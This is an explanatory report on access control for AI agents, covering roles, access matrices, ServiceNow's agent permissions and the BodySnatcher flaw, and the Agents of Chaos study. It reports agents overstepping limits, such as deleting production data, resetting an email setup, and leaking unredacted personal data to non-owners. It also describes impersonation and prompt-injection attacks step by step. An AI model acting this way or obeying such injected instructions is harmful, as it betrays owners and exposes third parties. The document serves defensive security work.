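# Access control for AI agents: authenticating users, authenticating agents to tools, and reviewing permissions with access matrices

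## Users, agents and tools: the basic terms of access control

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may use which data, functions and machines. Most of its vocabulary dates from the 1960s to the 1990s, when a program that requested access did only what its programmers had written. That vocabulary fits AI agents awkwardly. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and calls tools to carry out a task, and a tool is any outside function the agent can call, such as a database query, an email service or a payment interface. Because people give the agent instructions and the agent acts on systems that hold data and money, an organisation that runs one has to decide who may use it and what it may do with each tool.

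Developers created 177,436 agent tools in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, according to a count cited in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources. A rising share of these tools take actions.

### One request, from the user to the tool and back

Suppose an accounts clerk asks an agent to summarise this month's unpaid invoices, which suppliers send to a shared mailbox. The clerk signs in and types the request. The agent's software sends the model this request, along with standing instructions from the operator (the organisation that set the agent up) and a list of available tools. The model produces structured text that names a tool and its input values, such as a mail search and a date range. The software, not the model, then turns that text into a call to the mail service and attaches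 a credential. The mail service returns the messages, the software adds them to the model's input, and the model produces either another tool request or the summary that the clerk reads. A long task may repeat this loop dozens of times.

Identity matters both between user and agent and between agent and tool. The agent's software must establish that the person typing is the clerk, and the mail service must establish what is calling it and, ideally, on whose behalf. Security specialists use the word "principal" for anyone or anything whose identity and authority matter to an access decision, so the clerk, the operator, the agent and the mail service are all principals.

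A strict user login does not protect a mail service that accepts calls from anyone. Even when the user logs in and the agent authenticates to the mail service, the service may receive a valid credential that identifies the agent but not the clerk who made the request. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in every environment.

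### Authentication, authorization and enforcement

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request. Authorization decides whether an identified principal may perform a given action. Enforcement allows or blocks the action, and the code that does this, outside the model, is the enforcement point. Each of the three can fail while the others work, even though a single login screen can make them look like one step.

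The ServiceNow AI Platform, which businesses use to run workflows and agents, had a flaw in authentication between user and agent. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that the flaw could let someone who had not logged in impersonate another user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. Choosing users' permissions correctly would not have prevented this, because the attacker would have had the permissions of the impersonated user. ServiceNow patched the instances it hosts in October 2025.

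Tools often do not authenticate the agents that call them. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for such connections, and *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) reports that 40.55% of about 7,973 live servers exposed their tools without any authentication. A smaller audit, *Exposed by Design* (2026), found that 380 of 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, the usual procedure for granting a program limited access. Some of those servers did require a fixed token or key, but the fixed tokens documented in the audit were often predictable or empty, which is little better than no authentication. The audit also counted 687 tool instances, across a wider pool of 640 servers, that offered operating system command execution to any caller.

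Authorization can fail even when authentication works, as happened at the software company PocketOS in April 2026. A coding agent used a genuine token to delete much of the company's data from the preceding three months, including production data. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports that, according to PocketOS's Crane, the company had created the token to add and remove web domains at its hosting provider, Railway. Nobody at PocketOS realised that the token also gave authority over Railway's whole programming interface, including the command that deletes storage volumes.

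An enforcement failure occurs when a rule is correct but the code doesn't apply it. This happened in early 2026 with Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that draws on a worker's mail and files. Customers had set policies to keep it from using email labelled confidential, but a "code issue" let it pick up labelled items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Microsoft's advisory as described in Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Customers reported the fault on 21 January, and the advisory is dated 3 February. An officer who reviewed only the written policy during those two weeks would not have found the fault.

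An instruction to the agent such as "never make a payment" does not count as enforcement, because the model that must obey it also proposes the payments. Surapani and colleagues grant that training can make models propose forbidden actions less often, but they still want separate code to make the final decision, using the model's output as one input. Code placed close to the model has the most information about the task but is easier to bypass, while code placed close to the data is a stronger barrier but often has only the credential to base its decision on.

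### Roles, and the access matrix

A permission is the right to perform one operation on one resource. Granting permissions to each person individually works in a small office but becomes impractical in a large one. If 200 clerks each need the same 30 permissions, an administrator has to make and check 6,000 grants. Role-based access control (RBAC) reduces this number by assigning permissions to roles and roles to people. The administrator gives the 30 permissions to the role "accounts clerk" and gives that role to the 200 clerks, for a total of 230 grants. Each new clerk requires one more grant.

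Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, gave the idea its first general formal description, though banks and database systems already used roles in various homemade ways. Both worked at NIST, the US standards agency, and their target was the official American security criteria of the time, which recognised two sorts of control. Discretionary control let users pass on access to whatever they controlled. Mandatory control relied on military-style secrecy labels. Neither suited a hospital. The hospital owns the records, not the doctor who reads them, and a doctor who may prescribe medicine has no business handing that power to a nurse. Ferraiolo and Kuhn tied access to job function instead, with three rules:

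- a user can carry out a transaction only with an active role;
- the active role must be one the user is authorized to hold;
- the transaction must be one that the role allows.

The third rule is an "only if" condition, so it allows further restrictions. For example, a trainee supervisor can hold the supervisor's role and still have fewer powers.

Four years later, *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) set out the version that most later work builds on. This model has users (U), roles (R), permissions (P) and sessions (S). The relation UA ⊆ U × R assigns users to roles, and PA ⊆ P × R assigns permissions to roles. Each session belongs to one user, who activates some or all of the roles that UA allows. The session has every permission p for which (p, r) ∈ PA for some active role r. A manager can therefore leave a powerful role inactive during ordinary work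 and activate it when a task requires it.

Sandhu and colleagues cared at least as much about reviewing permissions as about convenience. Their test of a true role is that finding out who holds it should be about as easy as finding out what it permits. Unix groups fail this test because two files define who belongs to which group, but finding everything a group can access generally means searching the entire file system. They also noted that RBAC does not control sequences of operations, such as the steps that turn a purchase request into an order, a limit that matters for agents. They mentioned that a "user" could be an intelligent autonomous agent, but set that possibility aside for simplicity. NIST dates the adoption of RBAC as an American industry standard to 2004.

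An access matrix lays permissions out for inspection. Its rows are principals or roles, its columns are resources or tool operations, and its cells hold the permitted actions. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, trace it to the operating system research of Dennis and Van Horn and of Lampson, several decades before agents existed. For the invoice example a small one might read:

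| | Invoice mailbox | Supplier records | Payment interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accounts clerk** | read, send | read, edit | prepare a payment |
| **Invoice agent** | read | read | none |

Each row of the matrix lists everything one principal may do, and each column lists every principal that may access one resource. Suppose a developer adds "make a payment" to the agent's row. The clerk's row still allows preparing payments but not making them, yet a clerk who can use the agent may now be able to have it pay somebody. A user's effective authority is what the user can cause to happen through an agent, and no single cell shows it.

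### Least privilege, service accounts and tokens

Least privilege is the rule that a principal holds only the permissions its work requires. Ferraiolo and Kuhn broke it into three steps: identify the job, determine the smallest set of privileges it requires, and restrict the user to that set. Agents make the second step hard because people want them to handle tasks that nobody listed beforehand. This tempts developers to connect every tool that might be useful.

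An agent can run under a service account, which is an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person. A company's nightly backup job, for example, logs in under a service account. The alternative is delegation, in which a user grants the agent some of the user's own authority. Either way, the agent has to present a credential to the tool. The simplest credential is an API key, a long secret string that works for anyone who has it, including someone who stole it. An access token is usually shorter-lived and shows what a service has authorized the bearer to do. A scope is a named set of permissions attached to the token, such as `files.read`.

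Scopes are less precise than they look. As Surapani and colleagues point out, `files.read` does not specify which files, for which task, or when the task is over, and `email.send` does not limit who can receive the email. A token might restrict the invoice agent to reading mail but still let it read the chief executive's. PocketOS had a worse problem because its token had no narrow scope at all.

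### The confused deputy

Careful permissions can still go wrong when one program acts for several parties. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's engineers wanted to collect usage statistics on a compiler, a program that translates source code, so they gave it permission to write files in its home directory. That directory held both the statistics file and the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

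The user had no authority over that file, yet every check worked as designed. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own privilege and the user's, and could not specify which it was using for a given write. A program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it is called a confused deputy. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. Under that scheme, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the user did not have.

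An agent that reads other people's text is open to the same trick, and the attacker does not need an account. Prompt injection is text in a message, document or tool result that the model treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. David C compares this with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop that attack because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next, so David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy".

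In the invoice example, the attack Surapani and colleagues sketch would go roughly like this. The clerk authorizes a summary. One supplier's email contains a line asking for a payment. The agent passes the job to a second agent that handles finance, without passing on the read-only limit. The payment service then receives a valid credential and pays.

There is some dispute over how fully prompt injection can be prevented. David C thinks it may never be fully mitigated. Surapani and colleagues agree that filters and special training don't stop every attack, and a success rate of even a few percent is not reassuring when the attacker can try again and the payment cannot be undone. But both also point to designs that do not depend on the model resisting. One of these designs, CaMeL, takes the plan only from the user's request and runs it in a separate interpreter, so an email cannot add a step,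 though this makes the system less flexible. Code around the model can therefore still block particular calls. David C also cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of a party while it processes that party's text. An agent reading suppliers' mail would then be able to do only what a supplier could do.

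### Requests that nobody wrote in advance

Hardy could say how to find the compiler's fault, which was to examine every situation in which it wrote a file. That would have been tedious, but the source code contained a finite list of those situations. No such list exists for an agent, because the model chooses its requests while the task runs, partly based on what earlier requests returned. This is the main difference between an agent, which Wei and Xiong describe as "a subject that writes its own program", and an ordinary program with a service account.

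When an agent can choose how to do a task, limiting it to the permissions its plan needs doesn't ensure least privilege, because another plan might need fewer. Wei and Xiong imagine an agent that has to draft a report from approved records. It could do the work locally or send the records to an outside analysis service. Even if a reviewer cut the permissions for the second plan to those strictly necessary, the agent would still have too much authority, because the first plan doesn't require disclosing the records. Limits on individual agents can also fail to limit what they do together. If two agents are each allowed one purchase, they could buy two of an item when the user wanted only one.

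Wei and Xiong's remedy is to authorize effects (which data goes to whom, how much money leaves the account) instead of access to tools. They have specified this model and proved properties of it under stated assumptions, but have not measured it in operation. Most organisations grant permissions tool by tool, before the agent has a plan, so a reviewing officer has to consider what the worst plan allowed by those permissions would do.

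## ServiceNow: who may start an agent and whose permissions it uses

On the ServiceNow platform, an administrator sets most of an agent's permissions before the agent has a plan, mainly through roles. Companies use the platform for internal work such as IT support tickets and HR requests, and they build agents in its AI Agent Studio. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, a product documentation page updated in September 2026, describes three controls. An access control list (ACL) sets which roles may start the agent. The "run as" identity sets which user account the agent works under. Role masking, which the page calls role filtering, limits which roles the agent inherits from the person who started it.

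### Permission to start an agent

An administrator can open an agent to any signed-in user, to users with particular roles (the default), or to the public, including guests who haven't signed in. If the administrator lists several roles, a user needs only one of them. The platform also has a stricter kind of rule that requires users to meet every condition and that no other rule can override, but administrators have to set it up outside AI Agent Studio.

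Before the Australia release, an agent with no ACL of its own was open by default. Instances (customers' individual copies of the platform) newly activated on Australia refuse access to such an agent until somebody writes an ACL. Upgraded instances keep the old default unless an administrator opts in to the new one.

An agent's ACL controls who may start the agent, but it does not limit what the agent does once it is running. An ACL that admits only the finance team does not stop the agent from reading HR records. ServiceNow calls the assumption that the ACL limits the agent's actions "a common source of confusion". The mistake is easy to make because an ACL on an ordinary file does govern what people may do with it. In an access matrix, the agent's ACL fills a single column, with a heading such as "start this agent", and a reviewer still has to find out which permissions belong in the agent's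 own row.

ACLs can also be too strict. A workflow may call several agents, each of which may call tools, and some of those tools have their own ACLs. The run fails unless the identity it uses satisfies every ACL, including those on components that this run would never have used. A busy administrator will probably fix a failing agent by adding roles until it works.

### The requesting user's account or a fixed one

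By default, an agent runs as the person who started it, with that person's roles. ServiceNow calls this a dynamic user. An agent can instead run as an AI user, which is effectively a service account, with roles that stay the same whoever starts the agent. ServiceNow's *Build your agent* recommends the dynamic user unless the agent needs access that the requester's roles don't provide.

Role masking works only with the dynamic user. The administrator lists approved roles, and the agent runs with only those of the user's roles that are on the list. A mask can therefore remove roles but never add one, as ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* explains. If a workflow and an agent inside it both have masks, the agent keeps only the user's roles that both masks approve. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* warns that without any mask, the agent inherits every role in the user's session.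 ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent* requires a mask for dynamic users, though administrators with elevated access can override the requirement.

For example, a hypothetical company's mask approves the roles "employee" and "support", and its AI user holds "support" and "HR". The cells list the roles the agent works with.

| Who starts the agent (own roles) | Dynamic user, no mask | Dynamic user, masked | AI user |
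|---|---|---|---|
| **Accounts clerk** (employee) | employee | employee | support, HR |
| **Support engineer** (employee, support) | employee, support | employee, support | support, HR |
| **Administrator** (employee, support, admin) | employee, support, admin | employee, support | support, HR |

An agent that runs as a dynamic user gives the clerk convenience but no new authority, whereas one that runs as an AI user can open an HR file that the clerk who started it cannot. ServiceNow intends this, and its documentation gives the example of a run that would fail under a low-privileged user's roles but succeeds under an AI user's. This can be useful. An agent might, for example, tell employees how much leave they have left, using a table they should not be able to browse. But then only the agent's tools and the model's behaviour prevent the clerk from seeing the rest of that table. The agent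 is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler at Tymshare, with one authority of its own and another belonging to the user.

The extra authority also travels. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* sets out the order of checks:

1. The platform compares the workflow's ACL with the roles of the person who started it.
2. It applies the workflow's mask, or switches to the workflow's AI user.
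3. It compares the agent's ACL with the roles left after step 2.
4. It applies the agent's mask or switches to the agent's AI user.
5. It compares the tool's ACL, if there is one, with the roles left after step 4.
6. If the tool is a "skill" (a packaged prompt) with a mask, it applies that mask too.

After the first step, the platform checks the original person's roles only if they have been passed down. Suppose the clerk starts a workflow that runs as an AI user with the HR role, and the workflow calls an agent whose ACL admits only HR staff. The check passes because the platform checks the AI user's roles. If the agent runs as a dynamic user, it also takes the AI user's roles, because the workflow invoked it. So a reviewer who sees "dynamic user" on an agent's settings page can't tell much about its permissions without knowing what can call it.

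A low-privileged person can also influence actions outside their own roles when an agent runs as a dynamic user. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* describes tests by the security firm AppOmni in which such a person put instructions into a data field and waited for the agent of a colleague with more privileges to read them. That agent then called on other agents, which opened restricted records and changed data. This prompt injection attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on. By default, the platform had grouped agents into teams and let them find one another. ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intentional and clarified its documentation.

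A mask should reduce the harm in a case like this, since an agent without its user's administrator role has less to misuse. But a mask's list of approved roles grows when several business units share an agent, because each can add the roles it needs without affecting the others' entries. A person who holds many roles will then pass more of them to the agent than any one task requires. Custom code is a worse problem. ServiceNow warns developers that a script tool written with the platform's ordinary database interface bypasses the permission checks on tables, and tells them to use a secure version instead. Removing roles from the agent may not change which tables a script that uses the ordinary interface can read, so a reviewer would have to look at the code or ask someone who has.

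### Whose name goes in the log

Even when an agent runs as a dynamic user, its changes may not be logged under the requester's name. In *Why Are AI‑Generated Work Notes Showing Null as the User?* (2026), a thread on ServiceNow's community forum, a customer with a dynamic user configured found that the agent's notes on a record showed "null" as the author, where they had earlier shown "AI". In *Now Assist AI Agent updates to Incident shows AI did it instead* (2026), another customer had replaced an older chatbot function with an agent and found that comments once logged under a person's name now appeared as AI. A forum member replied that this was correct, because the agent makes the update under a system identity. Two forum threads are thin evidence, and the cause may be a bug or a local setting, but they are a good reason to run a test and read the resulting log before relying on it.

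An AI user has the same account name for every requester, so an entry under that name cannot identify the person who made the request. An investigator has to match the entry against another record. ServiceNow's *Security & Privacy tab in AI Control Tower* describes at least a partial one, a list of access failures in the management console that includes the ID of the user who ran the agent.

### Agents that start without a user

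An agent can also start on a trigger: a new or changed record, an incoming email, or a time of day. Nobody has typed a request, so the agent has no requester whose roles it can use. ServiceNow's *Building AI Agents Guide* gives developers three ways to choose a user instead. They can take the user from a field on the record, name a fixed user, or write a script that picks one.

The guide's sample workflow starts whenever somebody files a high-priority incident. Its script runs the workflow with the permissions of the person assigned to the incident, or of a fixed account if nobody is assigned. The assigned person didn't request the run and may not know about it. Anyone who can file such an incident can start the workflow and write some of the text it reads. The sample does include an approved list of roles, which helps.

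ServiceNow's documentation does not make clear how much of an agent's authority comes from the chosen user. *Add a trigger to an AI agent* treats the choice as a logging setting that determines which user the agent "is identified as" when it runs. *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* describes triggered agents as running in a system session rather than an individual's, with masks still in force. If both are right, a log could name an engineer whose roles the agent never used. An officer could test this by setting up a harmless trigger that has the agent try to open a record the named user cannot open.

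An AI user is easier to reason about here because it has the same roles whether a person or a timer starts the agent. Log entries also appear under an automated account rather than under the name of an employee who never requested the action. ServiceNow generally prefers the dynamic user, but an AI user may well be the better choice for a scheduled job with a fixed purpose and few roles.

### Supervised execution

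ServiceNow's last safeguard is supervised mode, which can be set on individual tools and requires a person to approve a tool's action before it happens. ServiceNow suggests this mode for sensitive or critical actions. In an example from ServiceNow's *Use an AI agent action*, an agent drafts notes on how an incident was resolved. The automated process pauses until a support worker has reviewed the notes, then sends email notifications.

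Human approval is a sensible defence against a model that has misread a request, because the person can see that the proposed action is wrong. It protects much less against a dishonest requester. If the requester is also the approver, no second person checks the action, and the approval does not prove who the requester is.

### BodySnatcher

All of these controls depend on the platform correctly identifying the user. In October 2025, Aaron Costello, AppOmni's chief of security research, found that it sometimes failed to do so because of CVE-2025-12420, the authentication flaw mentioned earlier, which AppOmni named BodySnatcher.

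Many companies let employees reach ServiceNow's chatbot from outside programs such as Slack. When a message arrives that way, ServiceNow needs to verify both the program and the person using it. AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability* reports that, for a set of connections ServiceNow had added for AI agents, the check on the program relied on a secret that was identical in every customer's instance. The platform then linked the sender to an employee's account by email address alone, without requiring a password, single sign-on or a second factor. Because email addresses are usually easy to find, supplying one doesn't prove that the sender controls the account.

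The most useful part of Costello's account compares the flaw with and without an agent. Without one, he rated the net risk "relatively minimal". An outsider could message the support staff in an administrator's name and hope somebody acted on it, but could not see the reply.

With an agent, the outsider no longer needed to fool a person. One of the example agents that ServiceNow supplied to customers was for managing records, and it could create them in any table, including those for user accounts and role assignments. In a demonstration, Costello posed as an administrator and had the agent create a new account and give it the administrator role, which gave access to the whole platform. The agent asked for confirmation before each step, and Costello gave it while still posing as the administrator.

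Costello also found that an agent could run outside testing even if the customer had not deployed it to a chat channel, which had generally been thought necessary. The agent only had to be active, and the apparent user had to have the necessary permissions. A company could therefore have been exposed through an example agent that nobody there had ever opened.

AppOmni calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but it sells a product for protecting ServiceNow agents, which is reason for some caution about the claim. ServiceNow's description, reproduced in NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, is drier and covers only the impersonation. But ServiceNow also scored the flaw at 9.3 out of 10, so the two companies largely agree on how serious it was. ServiceNow filed it under "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which fits the agent's excessive permissions better than the missing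 identity check that let an outsider reach the agent.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and on 30 October ServiceNow fixed most of the instances it hosts. Customers who run the software themselves had to install the update. ServiceNow disclosed the flaw on 12 January 2026 and, according to CyberScoop, had no evidence that anyone had exploited it before the fix. On 14 January, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" in the flaw's CVE record.

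That is reassuring but not conclusive, because the attack would have been hard to detect. Costello told TechInformed that investigators cannot tell from conversation logs whether the user who began a conversation was an impostor. He advised them to look for indirect signs, such as an administrator's request from an unfamiliar network address or a new account with an outside email address.

### What would have stopped the attack

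Correct roles that depend on the user give no protection if the login is faulty. In the invented company above, an outsider who poses as the administrator gets the administrator's row. The ACL admits the impostor however strict it is, and an unmasked agent runs with all three of the administrator's roles.

Limits set on the agent itself protect better against an impostor. The masked agent in the same row still lacks the admin role, because the approved list doesn't depend on who the user claims to be. If the agent runs as an AI user, the impostor can't get more than the AI user's fixed roles. However, the impostor no longer has to pose as an administrator to get those roles and can pose as any employee who may start the agent.

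Of the changes that AppOmni and ServiceNow made or proposed, only stronger account linking would have stopped the attack at the start. If the platform had required a second factor before linking an outside sender to an account, knowing a user's email address would not have been enough to impersonate them. AppOmni cautions that changing the account-linking setting alone does not fix this, because the script that links the accounts must also perform the second-factor check. ServiceNow's immediate fix included replacing the shared secret, which shuts out anyone who knew the old one. But where an email address is still the only evidence of who is writing, anyone who obtains the new secret can impersonate users again.

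Enforcing single sign-on for ordinary logins would not have been enough. Costello points out that an outsider could have used such a powerful agent to change the login settings, or to do the damage without ever logging in.

Narrower agents would have limited the damage. ServiceNow removed the record-managing agent after the report, which closed the route to a new administrator account but would not by itself have prevented impersonation. Customers who had built an equally powerful agent would still have been exposed. ServiceNow's *Record management AI agent*, updated in August 2026, documents an agent with the same name and a tool for creating records. This agent now has two approved roles for data access, and neither is the administrator role. If its tools respect table permissions, someone impersonating an administrator should not be able to use it to create another administrator. Switching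 off unused agents also limits the damage, and AppOmni suggests starting with those that ServiceNow's console flags as idle for more than 90 days.

AppOmni recommends that a designated reviewer approve each agent before it goes into production. This review might catch an agent that can write to any table, but it does not prevent impersonation. Requiring approval for individual actions is a separate control, and it failed in the demonstration because the request for confirmation went back to the impostor. If the request had gone to a second administrator through a channel with a secure login, that administrator could have refused to create the account. The impostor could still have impersonated people and used any tool that did not require approval.

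## The Agents of Chaos study: can an agent tell who is giving it orders?

ServiceNow's code decides who a user is before an agent runs, and BodySnatcher worked because that code accepted weak evidence of identity. Some personal agents leave this decision to the model. Several people can write to the agent's chat channel or inbox, and the model infers from the messages whose requests to follow. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let twenty AI researchers freely test six such agents for two weeks.

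### The laboratory

The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to chat services, files and tools. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents ran on isolated virtual machines, had email accounts and used private servers on Discord, a chat service. They had unrestricted access to a command line, in some cases with administrator rights, and no limits on which tools they could use. They could also rewrite the files that held their own instructions.

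Each agent had an owner, who set it up and kept administrative control over it. Everyone else was a non-owner. The agent's standing instructions named the owner, but the model had no reliable way to check whether a message came from that person.

The testers were volunteers from the lab and interested collaborators, and they could attack the agents however they liked. Shapira and colleagues wrote up eleven cases that exposed a problem and five in which the attack mostly failed. They wanted to show that certain weaknesses exist, which takes only one example of each, and did not try to estimate how often those weaknesses occur.

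### Requests from people who were not the owner

Non-owners often got what they wanted without pretending to be anyone else. The agents Doug and Mira ran commands and listed, created and transferred files for a researcher who was not their owner. Ash gave another researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the text of nine unrelated emails. The researcher had accused Ash of a privacy breach and said that time was running out.

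The team had planted invented personal details in a mailbox that Jarvis could access. Jarvis refused when the non-owner asked directly for the Social Security number in an email. When the non-owner asked for the full email instead, Jarvis sent it with the Social Security number, bank account number and medical details unredacted.

In another case, a non-owner asked Ash to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup and asked for confirmation. The non-owner confirmed, as the impostor had in the BodySnatcher demonstration, and Ash did the reset. Ash's owner had to reinstall the setup, and the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

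### Posing as the owner

After Ash refused a non-owner's requests for information about other users, that person changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. Ash detected the impersonation in the same channel because the account's fixed Discord user ID didn't match Chris's. The impostor then opened a new private channel under the same name. Ash couldn't access the earlier conversation there, and it accepted the impostor as Chris. It complied with a request to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and tool settings, and let the impostor reassign administrative access.

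After the two weeks, a researcher used this method again and got Ash to email its contacts an urgent message accusing a made-up person of planning violence. Several participants wrote in to ask what was going on.

In a different impersonation, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira from his own address, claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. Both agents refused to believe it. But they checked the story by asking Andy's Discord account, which the impostor supposedly controlled, so a real impostor could have given the same reassuring answer.

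### What the refusals show, and how often attacks work

Some refusals were firmer. One agent resisted more than 14 variations on fake administrator tags and similar tricks. An agent also refused to forge an email's sender address, however harmless the researcher made it sound. Jarvis, which had leaked the planted emails, refused to alter them on the server, even after a non-owner pointed out that it technically could.

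These cases don't show how often impersonation succeeds. Several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and the team did not record every failed attempt. The display-name trick might work half the time or one time in fifty. The cases also don't show whether Claude resists impostors better than Kimi. The reported successes were against Ash, which ran on Kimi, but Doug and Mira, which ran on Claude, received a different and clumsier attack.

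### Why a name is not a credential

Authentication needs evidence that an impostor would find hard to produce, such as a password, a signed token or an account ID from a service that has checked the login. A display name is weak evidence because its user can change it in seconds. The claim "I'm your creator" is weaker still, because anyone who can write to the agent can type it.

Better evidence does not help much if the model can weigh it against everything else in the conversation. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's permanent user ID to the agent's instructions. That would probably have defeated the display-name trick, but they call it a partial fix that is harder to apply across services without stable IDs. The model would also still make the comparison itself, and the ID would be one piece of text among many. A program that compares two IDs gives the same result in every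 channel, whether or not the sender sounds upset.

A model's judgement can vary. The same researcher asked Doug and Mira, which both ran on Claude Opus 4.6, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Doug later warned Mira about the pattern, and Mira's replies became more cautious. A credential check with the same settings for both agents would have given the same result each time.

A credential check accepts a stolen account or token. As with BodySnatcher, it can also rely on evidence as weak as a display name.

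### A permission table outside the model

In *The Workload–Router–Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose taking the decision away from the model. Their vLLM Semantic Router sits between applications and language models and chooses which model handles each request. Most of the paper is about cost and speed, but one of its 21 proposals uses the router for access control.

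Under this proposal, a request carries a token that states the sender's identity and role. The model may propose any tool call. Before the tool runs, the router checks the role, the tool and the type of operation against a table:

| Role | What the table allows |
|---|---|
| **Owner** | all tools and operations |
| **Non-owner** | read-only tools |
| **Peer agent** | communication tools |
| **System** | the scheduler and the agent's periodic check-ins |

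The router can block a forbidden call and return an error to the model, or it can remove forbidden tools from the list it sends to the model, so that the model is unlikely to propose them. Chen and colleagues point out that LiteLLM, an existing gateway for model requests, already offers both methods. They therefore consider the idea an engineering job rather than a research problem, but they report no test of the combined design.

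The router has to verify the token's signature, because decoding a token doesn't prove that its claims are true. A person typing in Discord doesn't present a token, so the agent's software would have to look up the person's role using the user ID that Discord supplies, then pass the role to the router in a form it can trust. If the software looked up display names instead, the false Chris would get the owner's row.

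### OpenClaw's tool filter

OpenClaw already filters tools. Chen and colleagues describe four stages:

1. A profile (minimal, coding, messaging or full) sets the basic list of tools.
2. Tools marked as owner-only fail if a non-owner tries to use them.
3. Agents that another agent has started get a shorter list.
4. The operator's configuration can override the result.

They object that the filter checks only whether the sender is the owner, so a stranger on Telegram and a trusted colleague on Slack would get the same tools.

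That description is too harsh, at least for current versions. OpenClaw's *Configuration — tool policy* documents a setting that allows or denies tools for individual senders. The sender's identity must come from the software that connects to the chat service, never from the text of a message. The setting accepts display names, but the documentation recommends fixed IDs for granting extra tools because people can change their names. A version for group chats may well predate the router paper, since *Add per-sender group tool policies and fix precedence (#1757)*, a code change made under OpenClaw's earlier name, Clawdbot, refers to software versions from January 2026.

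OpenClaw reserved only a few tools for its owner. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-2hm8-rqrm-xfjq* (2026) lists three, which covered scheduled jobs, control of OpenClaw itself and logging in to WhatsApp, but not the command line. It also reports that in versions up to 2026.2.17, a non-owner in a direct-message session could sometimes get past the owner check and reach more of OpenClaw's control functions than intended.

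OpenClaw's *Security trust model* excludes setups like the laboratory's, in which people who distrust each other share an agent, because everyone who can message an agent shares its authority over tools. It recommends deciding first who can talk to the agent, then where the agent can act, and assuming that the model can be manipulated. According to OpenClaw's longer security guide, the software by default ignores direct messages from unknown senders until the operator approves them. The study's non-owners were therefore using the agents in a way that OpenClaw's developers do not claim to make safe. The results are still useful because a shared team channel is an obvious place to put an agent.

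### What the table would have blocked

Chen and colleagues claim that every attack involving unauthorized tool use succeeded because no enforcement layer stood between the model's decision and the tool. This overstates what OpenClaw lacked, because the filter existed and the researchers had chosen not to restrict the agents' tools. Applying the proposed table to the cases is a more useful test.

| What a non-owner got an agent to do | Result under the proposed table |
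|---|---|
| Reset Ash's email setup | blocked |
| Delete Ash's files while posing as Chris | blocked, if the role depends on the user ID |
| Send the false accusation to Ash's contacts | blocked, if the role depends on the user ID |
| Run commands through Doug and Mira | blocked, unless the command line counts as read-only |
| Read out emails from Ash's and Jarvis's mailboxes | allowed |

The last row leaves a serious gap. Reading email is a read-only operation, so a non-owner could still have obtained the bank account number. The table distinguishes tools and operations but not whose data a tool returns. An officer would also need to specify the resource, for instance by letting non-owners read a shared calendar but no mailbox. The proposal's token can carry these narrower limits, but somebody has to write them. The laboratory setup lacked both enforcement and a rule precise enough to enforce.

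The command-line row is awkward for a different reason. The same tool can list a directory or erase it, depending on the text the model supplies. A router that checks only the tool's name has to allow both or forbid both, while one that tries to classify each command has to be right every time.

### What an owner's agent can still do

The owner's row allows everything, so the table offers no protection when the real owner starts the task. During the study, Andy reminded Doug and Mira to check their email and handle all replies. Andy was the owner, so a router would have given the resulting tool calls the owner's role. But other people had written the emails, so prompt injection could again turn the agents into confused deputies. A non-owner whom the table restricts to read-only tools in Discord could email a request that the table would block there and wait for Andy's next reminder.

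A document can carry instructions to an agent just as an email can. One non-owner persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and save a link to it in Ash's memory file. The document stayed on a website where the non-owner could edit it, and the non-owner later added invented holidays with special instructions. Ash responded by trying to get other agents to shut down. The table should have stopped a non-owner from having the link saved. But if Chris had liked the idea and saved the link himself, Ash could have read the non-owner's later edits while working with Chris's full authority.

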